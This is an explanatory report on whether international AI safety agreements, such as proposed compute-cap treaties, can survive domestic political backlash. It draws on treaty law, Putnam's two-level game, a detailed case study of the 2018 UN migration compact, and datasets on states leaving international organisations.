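# Domestic political backlash and the durability of international AI safety agreements

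## How do states join and leave international agreements, and why does it matter for AI?

An AI safety agreement is a commitment between states, binding or not, meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. States have made several nonbinding ones since 2019, and researchers have proposed binding ones that would cap or halt the development of the most capable systems. Any such agreement would have to outlast the governments that made it. Elections bring in leaders who opposed a deal, some of whom won office by opposing it, and international law gives them several ways to leave. How hard it is to leave depends on the kind of agreement and how the state joined.

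### From negotiation to domestic law

A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that have consented to it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980, contains most of the rules for making and ending treaties. Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, which at an international conference requires two thirds of the states voting unless they choose another rule. Representatives of the states then sign the treaty. A signature can be enough to bind a state on routine business between two countries, but more important treaties usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the period between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

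A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A treaty usually takes effect only once a set number of states have ratified it, and some treaties also require ratification by particular states. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need a requirement of this second kind, since a cap that bound neither the United States nor China would cover almost no frontier AI development.

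A treaty in force binds the state, so a new government inherits its predecessor's obligations. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also bars a party from citing its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. But performance still depends on the domestic statutes, budgets and agencies that would make a company stop a training run. A hostile government can let these decay without announcing that it is leaving the treaty.

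A nonbinding agreement is a text that states endorse politically but that creates no legal obligation. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, is now trying to clarify this category. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The phrase "as such" allows for some legal effects, since a nonbinding text can have force in a participant's domestic law and, as some committee members pointed out, can affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. Whether a text is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain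 and China is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations.

States can join and leave nonbinding agreements faster than binding ones. A leader can usually endorse a nonbinding text without asking the legislature, and a successor can disown it with a press statement. The 2018 UN migration compact was nonbinding, yet a wave of states refused to join it or left. This is a reason to doubt that agreements provoke less opposition when they oblige nobody to do anything.

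### How a state leaves a treaty

Withdrawal is a state's formal departure from a treaty it has joined. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can ordinarily withdraw either by following the treaty's own exit clause or by obtaining the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting an exit clause therefore makes withdrawal legally harder, but it may lead to disputes about what the parties intended.

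Under Article 62, a state may cite a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that a likely trigger for AI would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have. This would give members a reason to want to leave, but it looks weak as a legal argument because negotiators would have discussed the danger before signing, and therefore foreseen it. An election is an even weaker ground because it changes a state's opinion of its obligations, not their extent.

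A state that invokes one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow at least three months for objections. It remains bound until the notice takes effect, and Article 68 allows it to revoke the notice at any time before then. A long notice period can therefore give the state time to reverse its decision, for example after an election or a court ruling.

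Under Article 60, if one party's serious breach of a treaty radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own performance. This rule would plausibly apply to a compute limit, meaning a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model, because each state accepts the cap on the understanding that its rivals do the same. If one state cheated, the others might then be legally free to stop complying.

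### The two-level game

The Convention settles what a government may lawfully do, but whether a government will want to stay in an agreement depends on domestic politics. The usual starting point on that question is Putnam (1988). *Diplomacy and domestic politics* describes international negotiation as a game played at two levels. At Level I, a leader bargains with foreign counterparts. At Level II, the same leader faces parties, legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, who must accept or reject the result as it stands, because any amendment reopens the international talks.

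Putnam's central concept is the win-set, the set of all international deals that would gain the necessary majority at home. Governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would never accept more. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But if a win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, and the governments can't reach an agreement.

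The size of the win-set depends partly on the voting rule. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block one. The win-set also depends on what people expect to lose if there is no deal. Those who expect to lose little have little reason to accept an imperfect text, which is why Putnam thought large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States would make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Publicity can also shrink the effective win-set, because an issue that becomes a political fight often draws in groups who worry less about the talks failing.

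Suppose a treaty that caps training compute has the support of 70 senators, three more than it needs if everyone votes. Before the vote, an election replaces four of those supporters with opponents, which leaves 66. The deal is no longer in the American win-set, even though its terms and the conduct of foreign governments have not changed. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a negotiator cannot keep a promise made in good faith. In voluntary defection, the more familiar problem, a government could comply but chooses to cheat. Foreign partners often struggle to tell the two apart, and a government that is cheating has good reason to blame its legislature.

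Putnam was mostly concerned with getting a deal accepted once, but an agreement that has to last faces a similar test after every election. The later tests are easier in one respect, because a treaty in force does not lapse when support falls below the level needed to ratify it. Someone has to withdraw the state, and countries differ in how many veto points (domestic institutions that must agree to a change of policy) stand in the way. Putnam also defines ratification more broadly than the law does, to include any domestic decision needed to carry out a deal. If labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification in this sense has failed, however parliament voted.

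Domestic division can also help international agreements. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany promised fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. In each country, a faction that already wanted the policy was losing the argument until the international deal enabled it to win. The governments then carried out nearly everything they had pledged. This is only one case, and economic stimulus is easier to like than a ban, but it suggests looking for people in each country who would want AI limits for their own reasons.

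### Populism, sovereignty and other reasons to object

Populism, as the political scientist Cas Mudde defines it, is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims that it alone speaks for the people. In *Populism in Europe*, Mudde (2021) calls it a "thin-centred" ideology, meaning that it offers little guidance on policy and usually comes attached to a fuller "host" ideology, such as nativism on the right or socialism on the left. Its core is the moral claim that the people are one and their will is the only legitimate source of power. On that view, nothing may stand above the people's will, including a supreme court or, by extension, an international inspectorate.

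The sovereignty objection is a different argument, which holds that a state's own institutions should decide the matter, not an outside body. As a political programme it is called sovereignism, which LSE's *How the rise of sovereignism has changed politics in Europe* (2024) describes as a demand to restore state power against supranational institutions, with Brexit as the model case. A constitutional lawyer can make the sovereignty objection to an AI treaty without believing in a corrupt elite. Populists do not always make it, and The Loop's *Three myths about populism in international relations* points to many who engage with international processes when the issue, their ideology or domestic competition favours it.

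Eklundh, Stengel and Wojczewski (2024) warn that researchers tend to include elements of the host ideology, such as nationalism or anti-globalism, in the concept of populism, which makes it hard to distinguish a populist foreign policy from a radical-right one. Any statistical link between populist governments and treaty exits may therefore reflect those governments' nationalism rather than their populism.

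Many objections to an agreement are about ordinary policy or security rather than populism or sovereignty. A finance minister might think a compute limit is so low that it hurts the economy, and a higher limit might settle that disagreement. A defence minister might suspect a rival of training models in secret, and better inspections might address that concern. Someone with a sovereignty objection could reject even the limit they would have chosen themselves, because they object to who chooses it. Politicians mix these arguments freely, so a speech is weak evidence of which objection motivates them.

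Backlash is organised domestic opposition that aims to reverse or block an international commitment. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) distinguishes it from ordinary protest as opposition that seeks a return to an earlier condition, adopts extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream public debate. *The Mass Politics of International Disintegration* (Walter, 2019) separates exits decided by a small foreign-policy elite from exits with a strong popular mandate, won through a referendum or election campaign. The second type has more democratic legitimacy and draws far more attention abroad.

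### Two kinds of AI safety agreement

Most existing international agreements on AI are nonbinding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the main efforts up to early 2025, including the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics; the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process; and summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Many of these rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and none of the voluntary texts obliges a government to stop a company from training a model. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is an exception in form, since it is a treaty that states can ratify.

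Most binding proposals set a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk". The proposals also differ in what they would do about models above the threshold. One would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and forbid any above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The treaty the reviewers propose would require audits and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

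Two of the proposals specify how the restrictions might end. Finke imagines an agreement between China and NATO members that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps, each dependent on a relaxation condition agreed in advance. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and would halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Members of its agreement would gather their AI chips into monitored clusters, deny chips to outsiders, restrict dangerous research and answer violations with measures escalating from sanctions to destroying hardware.

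### Why binding limits need to last

Dropping a declaration of principles has little immediate effect. A limit on frontier AI development is more vulnerable to political backlash because it immediately costs companies that must hold back and an economy that forgoes the benefits of better AI. Its benefit is the absence of a disaster, perhaps years later, which voters cannot observe. Politicians who campaign against the limit can point to the losses, while its defenders must argue about what would have happened without it. MIRI expects that the research needed to make superintelligence safe may take years, long enough for a member state to hold several elections.

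A state that leaves may also gain a lead quickly. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. At that pace, a state that left with the chips already in hand could change the ranking well within one term of office. Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that members cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, in which case they stay mainly because leaving would damage their reputation. A leader who won an election by promising to leave may see that damage as a benefit. Other members who doubt that they can stop the departing state may then abandon the agreement and join the race, according to MIRI.

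Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons. In this reading, states accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they were convinced that nuclear war would be intolerable, and a similar conviction about AI would make them care less about sovereignty. But voters can replace a government that holds this conviction with one that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Technical progress poses a problem that older arms treaties faced in milder form. As algorithms improve, a given capability requires less computing power, so a fixed cap on computing power becomes less restrictive. Some researchers therefore want thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, but sending each revision back to every legislature would be far too slow and would reopen the domestic fight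 each time. MIRI would instead let a technical body adjust the thresholds immediately when delay poses a security risk, with the change standing for 30 days unless the agreement's council objects. That may be fast enough for the technology, but an outside body could then tighten the rules on a country's largest companies without a vote in its legislature, which is what the sovereignty objection is about.

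## What happened to the migration compact?

Some governments refused the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration in the name of sovereignty, even though it gave no outside body the power to tighten the rules a country must follow. The compact is a 34-page UN text with 23 objectives, covering matters such as border management, people smuggling, identity papers and the return of rejected asylum seekers. It created no court, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. Participating states report on their progress if they wish, and they meet every four years for a review.

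Nearly all of the withdrawals from the compact that the press reported in late 2018 were refusals to endorse it, announced before the UN adopted the text. Brazil was the exception, since it endorsed the compact in December 2018 and left the following month. The compact is therefore better evidence of how backlash keeps states out of an agreement than of how it drives members away, although its later history includes some of both.

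### A quiet negotiation

All 193 UN members agreed in September 2016 to work towards a compact on migration. At that meeting Sebastian Kurz, then Austria's foreign minister, called migration a global challenge and a shared responsibility. The United States left the process in December 2017, before formal talks opened. The Trump administration's reason, quoted in the Migration Policy Institute's *A Once-Smooth Path for the Global Compact on Migration Becomes Rocky* (2018), was that an international accord on migration "is simply not compatible with U.S. sovereignty".

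The remaining governments negotiated from February to July 2018, with Mexico and Switzerland leading the talks and Austria speaking for most of the EU's members. On 13 July they agreed on a final text. Müller and Gebauer (2021), in *Austria and the Global Compact on Migration*, found no sign that the Austrian government had serious reservations at that point. That same government, a coalition of Kurz's conservative People's Party and the radical-right Freedom Party, later rejected the compact.

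Hungary and Australia turned against the compact around the middle of the year. The law professor Elspeth Guild recalls that other governments were fairly relaxed about losing the United States and Hungary, since they did not regard either as a normal state on migration. Austria's reversal alarmed them far more, because it was known as a dependable supporter of the UN.

### Austria's reversal

The Freedom Party's leaders had paid little attention to the negotiations, which they saw as a technical matter. In September 2018 Martin Sellner, an Austrian leader of the far-right youth movement Generation Identity, launched a campaign called "Stop the Migration Pact". According to Hope not Hate's *The Far Right targets the UN Migration Pact*, Sellner wanted to pressure right-wing populist parties. The campaign used petitions, posters and a protest outside the UN's offices in Vienna. That month Heinz-Christian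 Strache, the Freedom Party's leader and Austria's vice-chancellor, told a tabloid that he was "absolutely critical" of the compact.

When Strache was asked on television why his party had objected only after the fringe groups did, he denied any connection and said the party had needed time to judge the finished text. Wegschaider (2018) points out in *Communication Breakdown in Austria* that the text had been final for months.

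Müller and Gebauer call the party's method "populist securitization", in which politicians present an international issue as a danger to the people and blame an elite for failing to protect them. They studied 159 Facebook posts that the party and its leading figures published about the compact between September and December 2018. A threat appeared in 98 posts, an attack on an elite in 54, and a promise to protect the people in 31, and many posts combined these. The elites included Angela Merkel, the European Commission, Austria's Social Democrats and the media.

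Only 24 of the threats the party warned about concerned sovereignty and self-rule. Others concerned crime, jobs, welfare and cultural identity. Most of its warnings were therefore about migration itself, and no assurance about who would make the decisions could have addressed them.

In mid-October Kurz, by then chancellor, announced that his government disagreed with 17 of the 23 objectives. On 31 October the government said Austria would not endorse the compact. Austrian diplomats feared for the country's reputation, and the coalition settled on abstaining in the UN vote instead of voting no. Strache's office had reportedly sent draft wording to the foreign minister, whose ministry had little say in the decision.

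A survey in November found that 49 percent of Austrians supported the government's refusal and 29 percent opposed it. Only 9 percent did not know what the UN compact was, although almost nobody had discussed it in August. Because the pollsters asked after the announcement, the survey can't show whether public opinion led to the refusal or resulted from it.

The coalition that refused the compact fell in 2019. Kurz then formed a government with the Greens, who had vocally supported the compact, but Austria's position stayed the same. Müller and Gebauer take this as evidence that populist securitization can lock in a foreign policy. But Kurz may simply not have wanted to reverse a decision he had defended in public, and the Greens may have cared more about other things.

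### More refusals, and a coalition breaks up

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Latvia, Poland and Slovakia backed away from the compact in the weeks around Austria's announcement. Italy and Switzerland said their parliaments would have to consider it first, which was awkward for Switzerland because it had helped lead the negotiations. Chile pulled out hours before the conference in Marrakesh where governments were to approve the text.

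Belgium's centre-right coalition broke up over the compact the day before the Marrakesh conference. The New Flemish Alliance (N-VA), a nationalist party in the coalition, had refused to support the compact, and Prime Minister Charles Michel had decided to attend anyway. The Global Observatory's *Global Compact for Migration*, written at the time, suggests that the N-VA had an electoral motive, because Belgium was to hold regional, federal and European elections in 2019 and the more extreme Vlaams Belang was competing for the N-VA's voters.

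Belgium still endorsed the compact, as did the Netherlands, where the government was also under pressure from the far right. Both governments issued explanatory declarations, statements of how a state understands a text it is endorsing, to guard against unintended consequences. The Global Observatory's article is scornful of the declarations because it was hard to imagine what those consequences could be. But they did allow two wavering governments to endorse the compact.

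On 10 and 11 December 2018, 164 states approved the compact in Marrakesh by acclamation, meaning without a recorded vote. The UN General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The five opponents were the Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States (UN News, 2018). IISD's *UNGA Votes to Endorse Marrakech Compact on Migration* lists Algeria, Australia, Austria, Bulgaria, Chile, Italy, Latvia, Libya, Romania and Switzerland among the abstainers.

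CityNews' *UN General Assembly endorses global migration accord* (2018) noted that the 152 votes for the compact were fewer than the 164 approvals in Marrakesh. Because 24 UN members did not vote, the difference does not mean that 12 states changed their minds in a week. Ten of the 17 states that opposed the compact or abstained were European, so the worldwide total understates the importance of the dispute in Europe.

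### Did the campaign move governments?

Politico's investigation, *How the UN migration pact got trolled* (Cerulus and Schaart), describes months of online agitation by far-right influencers. Legal Dialogue's summary, *Far right online campaign changed European governments positions on migration deal*, goes further and says that activists pressured mainstream parties into dropping their support. The best data on the campaign come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, but its researcher Jakob Guhl drew close to the opposite conclusion from them.

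Guhl explained the research in *Too little, too late* (2019), an interview with the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. The Institute searched public Twitter posts for terms it had seen people use about the compact, and collected 267,865 tweets from Germany for the second half of 2018. Hardly anyone in the dataset discussed the compact until mid-September, when far-right and populist influencers took it up. Sellner's petition was the most widely shared link in the dataset until the end of October and eventually gathered 83,000 signatures. The Institute found no visible corrections or opposing voices before November.

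The Institute examined the 100 most-watched YouTube videos about the compact. Of these, 75 came from far-right, right-wing populist or conspiracy channels, nine from reputable German-language media and eight from Russian state outlets.

The number of tweets rose eightfold after Austria's announcement on 31 October. Guhl concluded that political decisions had shaped the online discussion, not the other way round. He also warned against exaggerating the organisers' power, because the campaign could not have spread so far without ordinary users who already disliked migration. He contrasted it with an Islamist group's hashtag campaign in Germany earlier in 2018, which spiked and then vanished because few people outside the group joined in.

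The eightfold rise is good evidence that Austria's decision drew attention to the compact, but much weaker evidence of why Austria made the decision, which came after about six weeks of campaigning. The Institute took its search terms partly from extremist networks that it was already monitoring, so the sample of tweets may exaggerate how much those networks contributed. The tweets also came from Germany, so they can't show what persuaded the Austrian or Czech cabinet.

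The evidence that the campaign mattered is better for Austria. Neither the text nor the coalition changed between July and October, so something else must have turned the Freedom Party against a compact it had ignored. The government's official statement also contained translation errors, such as "planned migration" where the UN's German text had "regular migration". Müller and Gebauer found the same errors on the websites of right-wing groups campaigning against the compact. Somebody in government seems to have worked from the campaigners' version.

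The order of events in September is less clear. Müller and Gebauer date Strache's first criticism to 10 September, slightly before the Institute saw the subject take off on German social media. Strache may have been responding to activists in Austria who would not appear in the German data, or he may have helped start the surge in attention himself.

The campaign cannot explain the earliest departures, since the United States, Hungary and Australia had all turned against the compact before it began. Nor is it clear how much it explains the later ones. The Global Observatory's 2018 article describes a domino effect that began with Austria, and the timing fits, because governments that had left the text alone since July suddenly took a position on it. Several of them had opposed migration for years, though, and might have refused without any example to follow. (Whether exits are contagious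 in general is a matter for statistics on many agreements.)

In *‘Stop the Pact’!*, Rone and Fielitz (2023) compare Austria, Belgium, Germany and Italy to separate the campaign's effects from those of the political setting. Activists ran the same campaign in all four countries, but the governing parties and the history of street protest against migration differed. Rone and Fielitz look for a short-term effect on whether each country endorsed the compact and a longer-term effect on its immigration debate and policy.

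In the short term, the results matched the composition of the cabinets quite closely. Austria and Italy had radical-right parties in government, and both abstained. In Belgium, a nationalist party in government broke with its partners, who endorsed the compact without it. Germany had no such party in government, and Merkel's government remained one of the compact's main advocates. The campaign therefore failed to change the government's vote in Germany, where the Institute had measured it.

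The four cases suggest that online agitation changed policy mainly where a party in the cabinet stood to gain from it. In the terms of Putnam's two-level game, the campaign needed to win over only one coalition partner whose departure could bring down the government, rather than a majority at Level II. But four cases can't establish a rule, and Guild mentions an exception, Romania, which abstained under a left-leaning coalition.

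### Could a nonbinding text harden into law?

Opponents made some plainly false claims about the compact, such as that it created a right to migrate. Their legal argument was more respectable. The Migration Policy Institute reported that, as leaders travelled to Marrakesh, the Trump administration accused the compact's supporters of a long-term plan to turn it into customary law or "soft law". Kurz similarly said that Austria, by staying out, would make it harder for the text to become customary law.

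Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed anything. Soft law is a looser term for texts that are not binding but still influence governments and courts. The critics feared that judges and UN bodies would keep citing the compact as the accepted standard, and that governments would eventually be held to promises they had understood to be voluntary.

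The most plausible route is that nonbinding texts can influence how courts read treaties already in force, especially broadly worded human rights treaties. The Global Observatory's *Governing Migration beyond Washington* (2026), which strongly favours the compact, concedes that treaty obligations and judicial interpretation already leave elected governments less freedom on asylum than voters might think.

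A dispute about climate change gave the critics a newer example. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a nonbinding advisory opinion on states' duties to protect the climate. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly passed a resolution, also nonbinding, that called on all countries to comply with the obligations the Court had identified. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, the American delegate objected that the Assembly was treating nonbinding conclusions as binding.

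The reply starts with the compact's own wording. Its preamble describes it as "a non-legally binding, cooperative framework" that "upholds the sovereignty of States", and the text reaffirms each state's right to set its own migration policy. This is a strong answer on custom, because a customary rule requires states to believe they have a legal duty, and 152 states endorsed a document in which they denied having one. The climate case is also different because the Court based its conclusions on existing treaties and custom, not on voluntary objectives.

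The preamble is a weaker answer on interpretation, because a judge may consult a text without treating it as law. But refusing to endorse the compact gives little protection against that, because a court could still consult what 152 other states had endorsed. Refusal would help most under the persistent objector doctrine, by which a state that keeps objecting while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it. This may explain why the State Department announced in May 2026 that it had not attended a meeting. Its statement, which VOA's *The United States Rejects Mass Migration* summarises, says the United States "has persistently objected" to the UN's efforts on migration.

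Governments that want stricter borders also use soft law. On 15 May 2026, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 members adopted a nonbinding declaration that affirms a state's right to control the entry of foreigners. According to the Global Observatory, it meaningfully reinterprets how the European Convention on Human Rights applies to migration. The critics were therefore right that nonbinding texts can have legal effects, but they greatly overstated the danger of this compact. Müller and Gebauer report that leading Austrian legal experts were also unconvinced by the critics' warnings.

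### What later governments did

Brazil endorsed the compact in December 2018 under Michel Temer's outgoing government. Jair Bolsonaro took office on 1 January 2019 and withdrew Brazil from it that month. Brazil rejoined under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had defeated Bolsonaro, and by 2026 it was speaking at the UN for a group of Latin American supporters.

The United States has also reversed its position. The Biden administration endorsed the compact's vision in 2021, and the second Trump administration repudiated the compact again. "We do not recognize the Global Compact for Migration", its delegate told the General Assembly in May 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly*.

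Chile's position was steadier. It abstained in 2018 and became an observer in 2021, while insisting that this committed it to nothing. Its delegate said in 2026 that the decision to stay out had survived three successive administrations, and Chile took no part in that year's vote. Chile's record and Austria's under the coalition with the Greens suggest that a refusal can long outlast the politicians who made it. A new government can stay out without doing anything, but to join it has to put political effort into a symbolic text.

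The compact's four-yearly reviews show how support for it has changed. After the first, in June 2022, the General Assembly adopted a progress declaration without a vote, as the United Nations' *Progress Declaration of the International Migration Review Forum* (2022) records. Bulgaria did not block it but stated for the record that it considered neither the compact nor its reviews binding. After the second, on 20 May 2026, the Assembly adopted that review's declaration by 147 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions.

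The Czech Republic, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against, as they had in 2018. Slovakia also voted against, as did Italy, which had abstained in 2018. Hungary voted against in 2018 but not this time. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026) shows that Switzerland abstained again. The two votes were on different texts, so the comparison is rough, but the number of states in favour barely fell in over seven years, while the number of abstentions almost doubled.

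Abstaining did not always mean rejecting the compact. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Republic of Lithuania* (2026), Lithuania's UN mission said that the country had abstained over certain parts of the declaration and remained committed to the compact's 23 objectives. Italy, speaking also for the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia, was much firmer. It said that the four were not parties to the compact and did not intend to become so, though it noted in the same speech that the compact was voluntary and not legally binding. "Party" is a term from treaty law, so even professional diplomats were speaking of the compact as something a country was either in or out of.

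The division also weakened the EU as a negotiator. In 2018, Austria had spoken for most member states. In March 2026, Ireland spoke for 25 of the 27, all except Hungary and the Czech Republic. The text of that speech, EEAS's *Statement on behalf of 25 EU Member States* (2026), acknowledges that some of the 25 were not taking part in the compact either.

Work under the compact continues. A UN network supports this work through about 80 country and regional networks, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke of meaningful progress at the 2026 review, as UN Geneva (2026) reports. FES's 2025 assessment, *Global responsibility and national isolationism*, found the compact still far from fully implemented. The compact survived the backlash, but the backlash ended the idea that every country except the United States agreed with it.

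### Why being nonbinding did not help

Supporters kept answering their critics by saying that the compact was not legally binding. The Global Observatory's 2018 article argues that this kept them debating legal force and sovereignty, the issues their opponents had chosen, and left them little chance to explain the compact's purpose. The answer also failed to address most of the Freedom Party's warnings, which were about crime and welfare. Someone who fears that a document will encourage migration will not care much whether it is legally binding.

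Because the compact was nonbinding, governments could also skip building support for it at home. Many would have sought parliamentary approval for a treaty, and ministers would have had to defend its contents in public. The compact's drafts were online and its meetings were open to outside organisations, but Wegschaider, who followed the process for months, kept meeting migration specialists who did not know about the negotiations. Many Austrians first heard of the compact from people campaigning against it.

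Obscurity cannot be the whole explanation, however. At the same time, the UN negotiated a compact on refugees, which was also nonbinding and even less known to the European public. According to Guild, 181 states voted for it in December 2018, with two against and three abstaining. Austria neither opposed it nor abstained. The activists had targeted the migration compact instead, and with no campaign against it, the refugee compact passed with very little trouble.

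Once a campaign existed, the compact's legal form made it easy for a government to give in. The Global Observatory's 2026 analysis finds that the states that stayed out in 2018 suffered no significant harm. They kept their bilateral deals on returns and border control, which account for most practical cooperation on migration, and the compact's supporters had nothing of value to withhold from them. Staying out also brought immediate political rewards. Freedom Party politicians could boast that Austria had become a model for other countries without changing any Austrian law on migration.

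A binding treaty would not necessarily have done better. Governments that would not endorse a voluntary text were very unlikely to ratify a binding one, and a treaty with the same contents might have attracted far fewer than 152 states. But a treaty would have changed the position of a member whose government had lost interest. Bolsonaro only had to announce that Brazil was out, whereas under a treaty he might have had to serve a notice period first.

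The compact is as easy to rejoin as it is to leave, which is an advantage. Brazil and the United States both returned after an election. Missing a review or two does limited harm in migration policy, so an agreement that members leave and rejoin may be good enough. It would be inadequate for a compute limit, because a state could leave, gain a lead, and keep that lead after rejoining.

The explanatory declarations may be the most reusable idea from the dispute over the migration compact. They let the Belgian and Dutch governments answer the legal objection without refusing the text. The Netherlands still supported the compact in 2026, when it joined a group of states that welcomed the progress declaration while stressing that it created no new legal obligations. An explanatory declaration could not hold Belgium's coalition together, because the N-VA was concerned about an election. Such a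 declaration also risks confirming the suspicion that the text contains something to guard against. Even so, the drafters of a nonbinding AI safety agreement would lose very little by inviting explanatory declarations from the start, before a government under pressure has to choose between endorsing the whole text and refusing it.

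## Does populism make states leave agreements?

A fair test of whether populism makes states leave agreements has to include the departures that hardly anyone noticed and the populist governments that stayed in. Austria's Freedom Party, Jair Bolsonaro and Donald Trump all turned against the migration compact, and people remember these cases because the politicians were so vocal about them. Counting only such cases could exaggerate how much populism explains departures.

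### A century of exits

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) describe a dataset of exits from international organisations since 1914 in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* No common registry records changes of membership, so they searched news archives and added evidence from the organisations' own archives and other sources. They included only formal organisations, meaning those with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The data cover 534 organisations and 198 countries.

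They found 488 exits. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, all between 1914 and 2022, and the rest were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen even though there are now more organisations to leave. News archives probably miss some obscure exits from the early decades, but those gaps would exaggerate a recent increase rather than hide one.

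The researchers estimate that governments did not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw, and that about half of the states that did leave later returned. A less reassuring dataset, from Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, records more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits across 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. Some of those exits may have come without a threat, so these figures don't show what share of threats governments carried out. Still, that share probably depends on which organisations one studies and on how explicit a politician's remark must be to count as a threat.

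Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that populism and nationalism contributed to some withdrawals, but they find no systematic link between either one and leaving. They note that populist and nationalist governments are much more common than withdrawals, and that many never leave anything. That could be true even if populism made withdrawal much more likely. Suppose that in a given year populist governments give up 3 of every 1,000 memberships and other governments give up 1. Populism would then triple the risk of withdrawal, yet populist governments would keep 99.7 percent of their memberships. The researchers' statistical comparison of many countries and years is better evidence, and it showed no consistent effect.

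### Exit as a bargaining move

An alternative explanation is that states mostly leave, or threaten to leave, an organisation because they want to change it. Members compromise when they found it, but their power and preferences later shift. A dissatisfied member first seeks change through votes, money and diplomacy. If that fails, it can threaten to leave, and the other members must then decide whether to make a concession or carry on without it.

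The theory predicts which states will do this. A state whose preferences have drifted from the other members' has more to complain about and less chance of winning a vote. A state whose power is declining should act soon, because its threats will be less effective later, whereas a rising power does better to wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states with diverging preferences and states with declining power are both more likely to withdraw.

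In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. He won lower costs for the country, particularly in comparison with China, and then called off the withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

An AI safety agreement could face threats of this kind. A country whose lead in AI was shrinking would have reason to demand a higher compute limit early, while the other members still badly needed it in the agreement. They could meet that demand by raising the limit. They could do much less for a government that objected, on sovereignty grounds, to any outside limit. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* theorises that states leave treaties in two distinct patterns, principled and pragmatic, and the bargaining theory seems to fit the pragmatic pattern better.

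The history of the United States in UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, shows how hard it can be to tell the motives apart. It announced its departure in 1983 under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003 under George W. Bush, left again in 2018 under Trump and returned in 2023 under Joe Biden. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention improvements at UNESCO as a reason for both returns, which fits the bargaining theory, but also Bush's search for international support over Iraq and Biden's wish to limit Chinese influence. Republican presidents made all three decisions to leave, but also one of the two decisions to return.

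A longer list of American departures fits neither theory well. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* counts more than 160 times between 1945 and 2024 that the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organisation. These departures happened under both unilateralist presidents and others, which counts against blaming populism. They also happened outside periods of relative decline, when the bargaining theory predicts fewer.

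### Challenges to the finding

A populist election victory can itself move a country's preferences away from those of its fellow members. A study that compares only governments whose preferences are equally distant from other members' will miss this effect, and populism may look irrelevant even where it created the distance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the current Trump administration as this kind of outlier, on arms control among other subjects. In such a case, populism and divergent preferences partly overlap as explanations for leaving an agreement.

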